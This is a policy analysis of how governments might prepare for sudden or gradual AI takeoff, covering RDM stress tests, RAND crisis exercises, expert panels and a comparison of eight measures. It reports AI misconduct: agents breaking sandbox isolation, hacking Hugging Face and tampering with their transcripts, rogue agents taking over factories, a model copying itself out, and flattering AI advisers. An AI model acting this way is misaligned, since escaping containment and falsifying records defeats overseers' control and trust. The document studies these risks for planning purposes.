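A forecast of later AGI can stay in circulation after the forecasters have abandoned it. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, published on a small news site, Voss (2026) presented Kokotajlo's January revision as a delay from 2027 to 2034. The story appeared in October, after the AI Futures Project had already moved its forecasts earlier twice, and the project did so again four weeks later. One story proves little about the press as a whole, but it shows how a revision can count against a forecaster even after it has been replaced.

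There is less evidence about policymakers. The later forecasts did not end political interest in superintelligence. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins it "wins". But politicians can believe in a race without having any view of *AI 2027*, so the speech is weak evidence about the authors' standing.

Some of their opponents still respect their record. Kokotajlo published an earlier set of predictions, *What 2026 looks like*, in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo accepted the criticism. Planners need credible forecasts of both the technology and its effects, and a forecaster who is credible about the technology can evidently be much less so about its effects.

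Defenders can fairly say that a missed date doesn't refute a forecast that gave other dates a high probability. They can also point out that Lifland and Kokotajlo publicly graded their own scenario. The two found progress running at 65% of the scenario's pace and calculated that, at that rate, its takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A ministry that had started preparing for 2027 would still have been right to start. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates such people's views about where AI is heading from their views about speed and scale. If nothing dramatic happens by 2030, however, voters and ministers may not make that distinction. Nobody knows how much one missed date would damage trust, or whether it would also hurt people who never endorsed the date.

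### When drastic measures do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* is that measures designed for superintelligence can make the world more dangerous if AI advances gradually, which is a more serious concern than distraction.

Their main example is *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. If superintelligence is coming, this makes sense, because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, like electricity, and worry more about what people will do with it, from terrorism to exploiting workers. If they are right, nonproliferation concentrates power in a few companies. Many products then depend on the same model, so an attacker who finds one flaw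 in it can attack all of them, as computer worms exploited Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Few outsiders can do safety research that needs deep access to the models. And if somebody steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one, a society that relied on keeping AI scarce has few other defences.

Resilience relies on defences outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse fraudulent requests is unreliable. Email filters and browser warnings work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor describe most resilience measures as "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops. They admit that a few, such as encouraging competition and open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

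Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that compromise will work, since a measure that protects against one future may increase the danger in the other. This challenges the payoff table, which gives the mixed plan a score of 80 in a gradual takeoff on the assumption that its emergency measures hardly interfere with the rest of the plan. If a sudden takeoff has a 50% chance, the gradual-takeoff plan becomes better than the mixed plan once that score falls below 75. At 65%, the score would have to fall below about 62. Emergency drills would hardly reduce it, but a ban on open models could if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about its effects.

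### Replies to critics, and a change of emphasis

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, criticised the essay for saying little about recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the computer. A medical trial, for example, takes years however clever the drug's designer is. They conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves such self-improvement.

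*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's impacts may be gradual only at first, so slow adoption to date doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the normal-technology view of the labour market but not of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is normal at all, and he thinks its unforeseen capabilities justify extraordinary government action.

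Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in their May essay. They argue that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and that it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and freely available models are only months behind the best. Restrictions would therefore delay the spread of new capabilities by a few months, unless they became steadily harsher. They also note that programs much better than people at finding software flaws have been freely available for years, and that defenders learned to use them. They admit that the early internet went through a painful period when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids could be at real risk again.

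Their emphasis changed during 2026. In the 2025 essay, they rejected fast takeoff and saw no need to plan for it. In the July keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. In September, he wrote that people could lose control if AI research became a closed loop that excluded them, and that regulating this process would be more practical than regulating computing power. That proposal is in tension with the May essay, which listed acting on anticipated harm as one mark of an extraordinary intervention.

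In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in November that will, among other things, measure progress towards AI self-improvement. In its founders' first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in open-ended research. Kapoor and his colleagues still expect human and organisational change to determine the pace, and still call resilience the most neglected defence. But they now treat self-improvement, which could cause a sudden takeoff, as something to test and perhaps regulate. This brings them closer to their opponents on policy than the two sides' forecasts would suggest.

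### The mistake that cannot be corrected

Defenders of worst-case preparation answer all these objections by arguing that a society can scale back excessive preparations if takeoff proves gradual, but may not get a second chance if it has prepared too little for a sudden one.

This is a strong reason to hedge if preparation would help. In the payoff table, even the sudden-takeoff plan fails 70% of the time in a sudden takeoff. The argument also assumes that governments can undo their precautions, and Kapoor and Narayanan's historical examples are mixed. In the 1990s, the American government restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, then eased the restrictions after court rulings and a change of policy. But the surveillance apparatus that developed after terrorists began using dynamite never went away.

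Delay in a gradual takeoff can also be permanent if a few companies or officials use the time to entrench themselves. The asymmetry therefore supports some preparations much better than others. A government can throw away an emergency plan it never needed, but it would struggle to abolish a licensing authority once the largest AI companies relied on it to keep out competitors.

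## Exercises, expert panels and stress tests of AI plans

A government can test an emergency plan before needing it. Analysts can simulate the plan on a computer, officials can rehearse it, and experts can look for its faults. They may find out where the plan would fail and how to improve it, but they won't learn how likely a sudden takeoff is.

### How Robust Decision Making works

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a way of testing plans against many possible futures without first agreeing which is most likely. It grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s over computer simulations of war. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the fighting. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to provide insight rather than predictions. RDM analysts accept that limit and use models to explore what would follow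 from different assumptions.

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The planners list their goals, the plans they are considering and the things they don't know.
2. Analysts simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each plan fails.
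4. The planners revise the plans to deal with those conditions, compare what each revision costs with what it protects against, and start again if they are not satisfied.

In 2007, RAND stress-tested a southern California water agency's long-range plan, which had ignored climate change. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 simulated futures, where failure meant costing at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The analysts varied six factors, of which three mattered, and only in combination: less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. When the analysts added a check every five years, with corrections if supply was falling behind demand, the failures dropped to about 30. The agency chose a version that also added more recycling and storage, which failed in 25 futures.

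Planners who rank plans by a single expected value must first choose their assumptions, and one bad assumption can decide the result. When Congress debated federal terrorism insurance in 2007, its budget office and the Treasury assumed that future Congresses would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and concluded that the insurance would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the insurance would save money in a very wide range of cases. A careful expected-value planner could have found this too, but robust decision making (RDM) includes the search for such assumptions as a step.

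weeatquince (2020), in *How to think about an uncertain future*, argues that people who plan for the long term should borrow such tools, because expected-value calculations can look far more precise than they are. The essay points to banks, which since the 2008 crisis have mostly stopped ranking risks by likelihood. They assume that any risk on their list could materialise and ask how vulnerable they would be. That is a good way to find gaps. A bank that cannot afford to close them all still has to choose, though, and it is hard to see how it could do so sensibly without some idea of the odds.

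In RDM, planners consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask what they would have to believe to prefer another plan. They also have to choose how to judge the plans, for example by counting the futures in which each plan meets a fixed goal or by ranking the plans by minimax regret.

### An example with two unknowns

Suppose the planner doesn't know how far the first developer will be ahead of its rivals. A developer with a year's lead can stop to fix a dangerous fault, while one with a lead of a few weeks may not dare to. The table below splits each column of the original payoff table into one for short leads and one for long leads. The new figures are also invented, and for the first three plans they average to the old ones if short and long leads are equally likely.

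| Plan | Sudden, short lead | Sudden, long lead | Gradual, short lead | Gradual, long lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden-takeoff plan | 10 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Gradual-takeoff plan | 5 | 15 | 85 | 95 |
| Mixed plan | 10 | 40 | 75 | 85 |
| Revised mixed plan | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |

If the goal is at least a 30% chance of success, the gradual-takeoff plan misses it in any sudden takeoff. The sudden-takeoff plan and the mixed plan miss it only when takeoff is sudden and the lead is short. The original table listed a single figure of 25% for the mixed plan in a sudden takeoff, so it did not show that the chance is 10% with a short lead and 40% with a longer one.

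Knowing this, the planner adds an agreement that the leading developers will all pause together if one of them finds a dangerous fault. The agreement helps most when the lead is short, since a developer with a long lead can pause alone. The planner pays for it with money taken from slower institutions, so the plan loses five points if takeoff is gradual. The revised plan meets the goal in all four futures.

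If short and long leads are equally likely, the revised plan has the highest expected value of the four when the probability of a sudden takeoff is above 37.5%. A planner who puts that probability at 30% would still choose the gradual-takeoff plan, which has an expected value of 66, compared with 63 for the revised plan. The planner has found a plan that was not on the first list, but still needs a rough probability to choose. A real analysis would vary many more factors and run thousands of futures.

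### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND also runs AI crisis exercises with human participants, in a series called Infinite Potential. According to RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, there have been hundreds of simulations. In the published exercises described here, groups typically spend two hours advising the American president on a crisis that worsens or takes an unexpected turn halfway through.

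*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts, played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that deals with security crises. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

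The participants' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to respond forcefully and prevent a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw that they could hardly do both. In the second half, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI but didn't know how, with ideas ranging from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government had little ability to do so. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

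These are useful findings about missing powers and plans, but they are weaker evidence about priorities, because the participants had no budget to make them choose between the capabilities they asked for. Their list included backup systems for finance, food and health care, secure communications and a back channel to Beijing. They also identified some "no-regret" responses, meaning ones that would help regardless of who was behind the attack, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure. The exercise could not test whether these measures would help at any takeoff speed, because the scenario was set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise much like today's.

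In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a scenario called Two Moonshots, which they ran six times and which deals more directly with takeoff speed. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would keep a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures that would bypass normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought was left.

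The participants therefore acted on their own beliefs about takeoff speed. That fits the argument that belief in a short, decisive race encourages racing. But RAND did not give some groups a sudden takeoff and others a gradual one, so the exercise can't show how much of the difference came from those beliefs and how much from the participants' general attitude to China or risk.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the three exercises, which is about misuse. The researchers ran it ten times with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, but disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the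 people who might misuse them.

RAND's Girven describes the exercises as a way to bring structured feedback to a field that is still largely speculative. They do provide real feedback about officials, whose confusion over who could shut down what would probably recur in an actual crisis. But the AI in the exercises followed a script, so nobody learned how a real one would respond to being attacked.

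Canada held a similar event in spring 2025, when the think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full day of scenarios. *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI's report on the event, calls on governments to deal with the most challenging scenarios immediately because of their growing plausibility as well as the scale of the danger. An expected-value planner could accept that reasoning.

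### What a panel of experts thought feasible

In a *Delphi study*, researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds, usually showing them one another's answers between rounds. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran an online Delphi study with 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. In three rounds in January and February 2025, the experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measures were for preventing a catastrophe caused by AI.

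The panel was not optimistic about most of the proposed measures, and by the last round it had become more sceptical about their feasibility. The two most promising kinds were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI were among the worst. The panel also thought the US federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest starting with steps that don't require federal action, and with legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

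This is a serious problem for any sudden-takeoff plan that relies on compulsory audits, though it may be less serious than it looks. The experts were judging American politics in early 2025, long before METR's visit to Anthropic, and a frightening incident could change what is feasible within weeks. A measure that is infeasible today may still be worth drafting so that it is ready if such an incident happens.

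Agreement within a panel is also weak evidence that the panel is right. Experts who read the same papers can share the same blind spots, and several rounds of discussion may produce agreement without improving accuracy. A different 24 experts might have answered differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations with the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They would rather learn whether the disagreement is about facts, theories or values than push experts towards a consensus.

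### Writing out what happens next

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, proposed a test of AI policies that needs neither an expert panel nor a computer. Anyone proposing a policy writes a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, checking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives examples of proposals that might fail. Someone who wants the government to retrain office workers has to say which jobs they will move to and how long it will be before AI can do those too, while someone who wants to beat China to AGI has to say what America would do with a year's lead.

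The test changed the forecasters' own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI became superhuman at coding, but realised that neither could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it. They could easily have missed that gap if they had proposed only "an international agreement".

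The AI Futures Project also argues that making companies legally liable for harm would do little in the world of *AI 2027*, where a company has to decide whether to keep using an AI it doesn't trust while a Chinese rival is two months behind. That conclusion depends on the scenario, because in a takeoff lasting fifteen years, courts would have time to hear cases and companies would have time to change their behaviour. The AI Futures Project accepts that people with other scenarios in mind may reach other conclusions, and regards a good scenario as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint in a bid for a building contract.

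It also warns against relying too much on one story. People tend to judge an event more probable when they can easily imagine it, so whoever writes a detailed scenario may come to believe it. Brookings (2020) similarly warns that planners are more likely to cling to a first estimate when they work from a single scenario. *AI 2027* therefore presents several scenarios.

A reader of the proposal objected that every scenario assumes certain people have the authority to act. If a story has "the government" halting a training run, the author should say which official gives the order and what happens if the company refuses. The RAND exercises expose this kind of gap better, because someone in the room has to play that official.

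### Plans for when prevention fails

AI companies publish safety policies that say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what companies, governments and infrastructure operators would have to do together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself off a company's computers but fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was. Company policies have no clear trigger or joint procedure for that situation.

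Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts, such as several ministries counting on the same specialists. Companies might have to post a bond and lose it if they broke their commitments. Mengesha expects resistance, because firms that commit themselves in advance lose flexibility.

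Mengesha also recommends RDM for AI policy. This would require an *exploratory model*, which analysts run with many sets of assumptions without treating any of them as the best guess. Several think tanks could save work by sharing one such model and adapting it to their own plans. But they would also share its omissions, so their plans might all fail in the same future.

Deciding what to put in the model is harder. As with a regret table, planners would have to guess how much an audit or an emergency plan improves the outcome, and all of the model's thousands of results would depend on those guesses. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to challenge the assumptions of takeoff models and compare their predictions with events, as happens with climate models.

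Adaptive plans may work less well for AI than for water. A check every five years is enough for a slow change in climate, but a sudden takeoff could start and finish between two checks. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments may be too slow, and want governments to track several indicators continuously. They suggest triggers for revising any assumption that there is plenty of time, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Judging by Anthropic's figure of 26% in August 2026, this trigger could come soon, though the figure may not measure quite the same thing. Governments would also need the companies to report such figures promptly.

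### Catastrophe stories and insurers' estimates

Analysts can only simulate futures that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. They propose a routine for moving events out of the last group. One team writes detailed stories of how AI could cause a disaster. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again.

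The underwriters' part uses a standard insurance model. If *N* is the number of catastrophes in a period and *Z*<sub>1</sub>, *Z*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the losses from each, the total loss is

*X* = *Z*<sub>1</sub> + *Z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *Z*<sub>*N*</sub>.

In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate, and the expected loss is that rate multiplied by the average loss. For example, one catastrophe every 50 years with an average loss of $500 billion gives an expected loss of $10 billion a year. A constant rate would describe takeoff poorly, because the danger could grow from month to month, but Carpenter and colleagues also consider risks that change over time.

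They favour keeping the storytellers and the underwriters independent. This seems wise, since people who have spent weeks making a disaster vivid are badly placed to judge how likely it is. A separate underwriter can also reduce exaggerated fears by noticing how many unlikely things have to happen one after another.

The proposal is modelled on an American programme that makes insurers estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, under specified wind conditions. Insurers can estimate their losses sensibly because they know what they have insured in Atlanta, and they do not have to estimate how likely the attack is. An underwriter would have little more evidence than anyone else about how likely a rogue AI is to take over factories within two years. The method may therefore be better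 at adding scenarios to a planner's list, and at estimating some of the damage, than at providing the probabilities that expected-value planners need.

### The test that nobody has run

No published study has yet tested a full set of preparations across different takeoff speeds. One of the nearest attempts, *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026), proposes a method for checking universities' published policies against three levels of AI capability, in which AI assists people, does tasks they delegate to it, and replaces them. The method doesn't vary how quickly AI reaches these levels or test whether staff could follow the policies.

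Governments already have suitable scenarios. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, offers five, built from six major uncertainties. They deliberately leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can try out their own policies on them. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has another five, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. No one has published a comparison of how the same preparations do in each scenario.

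Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the Robot Insurgency exercise with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as a way to trace the attack quickly, to see whether they help. RAND could also vary how much time participants have. Some groups would have six weeks between the first warning and AI far beyond human ability, and others would have six years, with the same plan, budget and legal powers. With enough groups, assigned at random, the organisers could see which preparations people used at each speed and which were still awaiting approval when time ran out.

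## Preparations compared across takeoff speeds

Until someone runs such an experiment, planners have to compare preparations by argument, and some comparisons are easy. Suppose a measure adds 10 points if takeoff is sudden and 4 if it is gradual, but uses money and staff that would have added 2 points elsewhere in the plan in either case. Adopting it then improves any plan in the payoff table by 8 points in a sudden takeoff and 2 in a gradual one.

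A measure with a net benefit at either speed is a *robust preparation*, and adding it to a plan is better under all three decision rules. The plan's expected value rises whatever the odds, because the plan does better in both cases. Its worst outcome improves by 8 points. Regret also falls, even though the best available plans now include the measure too. Without the measure, the mixed plan falls 13 points short of the best plan in a sudden takeoff and 12 in a gradual one. With it, the gaps are 5 and 10.

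The planner can reach this conclusion without a forecast, as long as the measure doesn't change the odds of a sudden takeoff. If those odds are 50%, the measure raises the mixed plan's expected value from 52.5 to 57.5. If the measure also raised the odds to about 60%, that gain would disappear.

Other measures are more like insurance. Suppose the same measure added nothing in a gradual takeoff, so that the planner gained 8 points if takeoff was sudden and lost 2 if it was gradual. An expected-value planner should adopt it only if the chance of a sudden takeoff is above 20%. A maximin planner would adopt it even if the chance were one in a million. A minimax-regret planner with the mixed plan would also adopt it, though narrowly, because it lowers the plan's largest regret from 13 to 12.

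Mowshowitz's test from November 2026 is instead about when takeoff happens. A plan has to be ready for a takeoff in 2027 and have a fallback if takeoff comes later. Mowshowitz also admits having seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027, so no complete plan so far passes the test if it is applied strictly. The test works better for a set of measures, some of which should be ready within months while others stay useful for decades.

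### Eight measures compared

The table gives rough answers to four questions about each of eight measures. E marks an answer with some direct evidence, such as an incident, an exercise or a historical case, and J marks a judgement.

| Measure | Value if sudden | Value if gradual | Cost if unneeded | Effect on the chance of a sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government visibility into automated AI research | High (J) | High (J) | Low (E) | None or slightly lower (J) |
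| Security of model weights | High (J) | Medium (E) | Medium (J) | Slightly lower (J) |
| Emergency response plans | High if rehearsed (E) | Medium (J) | Low (J) | None (J) |
| Verification tools and the ability to pause | High if ready in time (J) | High (J) | Medium (J) | Lower (J) |
| Safety research that pays off within a year | Medium (J) | Low to medium (J) | Low (J) | Unclear (J) |
| Institution-building | Low if takeoff is soon (J) | High (E) | Medium (E) | Slightly lower (J) |
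| Safety-minded staff inside AI companies | High (J) | Low (J) | Grows each year (J) | Unclear (J) |
| Secrecy about research or plans | Medium to high (J) | Negative (J) | Grows each year (J) | Higher if rivals notice (J) |

Only five of the 32 answers are marked E, and even those five aren't based on measurements of how much the preparation improves the outcome. Someone with different judgements could reorder most of the table, so the reasons for the entries are more important than the entries themselves.

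### Measures that help at either speed

Visibility into AI companies' research is the strongest candidate for a preparation that is useful at any takeoff speed, partly because it would help planners find out which takeoff they are in. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Current reporting laws either don't cover AI that companies use only internally or don't specify what companies should report.

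Such figures would help to estimate *r*, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues cite estimates for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If these central values are right, progress would accelerate after full automation. But for two of the three subfields, the 90% range includes values below 1, at which progress would slow. A planner could move money to slower institutions if *r* turned out to be low, or to emergency measures if it turned out to be high.

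Visibility is also cheap. METR assessed Anthropic with a very small team. Permanent supervision would cost more, especially if it used resident inspectors, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants (an example Chan and colleagues mention). It would still cost very little compared with a data centre.

Security of model weights would matter most in a sudden takeoff, when a thief could gain years of progress at once. But companies already need it to contain their own systems. Chan and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI assigned about 1,200 AI agents to cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Chan and colleagues suggest running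 some automated research on networks with no outside connection. This would slow the research at any takeoff speed.

Some plans require limits on security. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that if countries rely on threats of sabotage to restrain one another, their security has to keep out terrorists but let rival governments see enough to know when to act. A country that made its laboratories impenetrable would weaken that arrangement. This is a drawback for planners who rely on such threats, but not for those who expect them to start wars.

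Emergency plans are easier to judge, because officials have rehearsed some of them. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise revealed missing powers that could have gone unnoticed in a written plan. In a later report in the series, Sytsma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 games about economic disruption and listed the capabilities and playbooks that participants thought a government would need before a crisis. Most such plans can be stored until they are needed. A plan for mass unemployment would also help in a gradual takeoff, though officials would then have time to write a better one.

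The ability to pause, which Barnett and Scher call an "Off Switch", takes longer to build. It consists of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They favour an eventual international halt, but argue that countries should build the switch before they agree on whether to use it. Even people who doubt that AI will escape human control might want the same monitoring and enforcement powers for use against terrorists.

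In a sudden takeoff, the usefulness of tools for stopping AI training and confirming that it has stopped depends almost entirely on when work on them begins. An inspector who can confirm within a day that a data centre has stopped training is valuable at any speed, but a research programme still two years from producing the necessary equipment is no help in a takeoff that lasts six months. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed controls to slow down every company except its favourite. Any mechanism strong enough to stop a reckless developer could probably also be used this way, so courts and legislatures need a say in its design.

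The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports broad support for several of these measures at a meeting in the US Capitol, where about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed "no-regrets" actions. The organisers drew up options including independent government testing of AI, contingency plans, trusted channels for companies to report incidents, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development in 2023, co-hosted and helped pay for the event, so the agreement may reflect who was invited as much as the merits of the measures.

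### Fast research and slow institutions

Institution-building and safety research that pays off within a year have nearly opposite strengths. The quick research is most valuable in a sudden takeoff, because in a gradual one later researchers, or AI systems doing research, would probably find the same results anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this argument about medicine. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until then.

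MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the conclusion that people should solve alignment and leave everything else to superintelligent AI. Some challenges arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. For example, a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and would then control the more powerful AI that came later. In other cases, the chance to act passes before then. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important space agreement lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

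Treaties, institutions and training also take time, and AI may not be able to speed them up. A head of government who knows nothing about AI at the start of a takeoff cannot learn ten years of background in three months, even with an excellent tutor. These delays make institution-building urgent, but they also limit how much it can help if takeoff is soon. A programme to train regulators that produces its first graduates in 2031 fails the first half of Mowshowitz's test, though it passes the second half very well.

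*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives a reason to value resilience in the many futures between abundance and extinction. Jackson expects frequent AI accidents because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and closely connected. A country's net gain from AI is then the benefits minus the harm from these accidents, so a country that adopts advanced AI second but handles accidents better could end up ahead. Jackson argues that resilience matters more as accidents become more severe, so it should also be worth having in a sudden takeoff, provided it is in place by then.

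Some institution-building can be sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing procurement rules that would prevent officials from using advanced AI, collecting the data needed to train AI for particular tasks, and setting standards for how AI advisers behave. Such standards matter because an adviser that flatters a minister during a crisis could do great harm. Fixing a procurement rule may take months, and the benefit lasts through a takeoff of any length, so this part of institution-building comes closest to being robust.

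### Secrecy and insider posts as insurance

Secrecy and posts for safety-minded staff inside AI companies look poor in the table, but both have a serious defence.

In a sudden takeoff, a company may have only days to decide whether to let an AI system train its successor, too little time to recruit people to take part in the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last years, and that replacing someone can take months or more. Whoever holds a position when takeoff begins will therefore probably still hold it at the end. If so, a few trusted people with access to the system and the authority to object could matter more than a large number of outside critics. As insurance against a sudden takeoff, these people would have to spend years in their positions before it begins.

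One argument for secrecy is that a company can publish a secret method later but can't withdraw it once it's public. Secrecy also protects a lead. If takeoff lasts six months and a careful developer is two months ahead, those two months may be the only chance to stop and repair a fault, and a theft would take that chance away. Some emergency plans would also be less useful if their details were public, because the AI systems they were meant to contain might have read them.

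The harm from secrecy depends on how long it lasts. Suppose secrecy adds 10 points in a sudden takeoff but loses 2 points for every year it is kept up. It gains a net 8 points if takeoff is sudden and takes one year, and loses 20 if takeoff takes ten years. If these are the only two possibilities, a planner maximizing expected value should choose secrecy only if the chance of a sudden takeoff is above 71%. If secrecy instead lost 2 points once, however long takeoff lasted, the threshold would be 20%.

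The harms of secrecy would accumulate over a long takeoff. Outside researchers can't find mistakes in work they can't read, and safety teams at different companies may solve the same problem several times over. Chan and colleagues warn that a group with secret access to the best AI could threaten existing institutions, for instance by using it to persuade key decision-makers. A longer takeoff gives such a group more chances to do this. A rival may also respond to secrecy by speeding up its own programme.

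The race model of Armstrong and colleagues also gives only limited support to secrecy. A company that hides its results still knows them, and when enmity is low, this can be more dangerous than making all results public.

Insider posts have different ongoing downsides. A talented safety researcher who spends ten years at an AI company may help it build more capable systems, and may come to share its view of acceptable risk. The company can point to the researcher as proof that it is careful, and regulators, universities and independent auditors have one fewer expert. Nobody has measured any of these effects, and some insiders clearly do useful work in the meantime, so the "low" rating in the table could be too harsh.

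People who expect a sudden takeoff can still favour openness. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the world makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and delays superintelligence until 2040. It stresses that this is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. The case for openness depends on that intervention, because publishing everyone's methods without an agreement to slow down could allow more companies to join the race.

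A planner can keep much of the protection that secrecy provides while reducing its harm. Most of the protection probably comes from hiding weights and training methods, and most of the harm from hiding how capable the systems are and what the company intends to do with them. A company could therefore guard its methods but report its capabilities to auditors. It could also set an end date. If the secrecy in the example lapsed after two years unless renewed, it would do at most 4 points of harm in a gradual takeoff, and the threshold would fall from 71% to 33%. Insiders could similarly have fixed terms, a guaranteed right to report dangers to a regulator, and jobs to go to afterwards.

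### Option value

*Option value* is what a planner gains from being able to decide later, with better information. Suppose a sudden takeoff has a 50% chance. A planner who has to choose now can expect 52.5 points from the mixed plan. One who learned the speed in advance could always use the right plan and would average 60, so perfect information would be worth 7.5 points.

Information about takeoff speed may come too late to use. Suppose the planner starts with the gradual-takeoff plan and gives up 3 points to be able to switch to the sudden-takeoff plan when a warning sign appears. The average result would be 57 if the sign always appeared in time and 47 if it never did. This strategy is better than the mixed plan only if the sign appears in time in more than 55% of sudden takeoffs. The 55% figure is optimistic, because it assumes that a planner who switches at the last moment does as well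 as one who prepared from the start.

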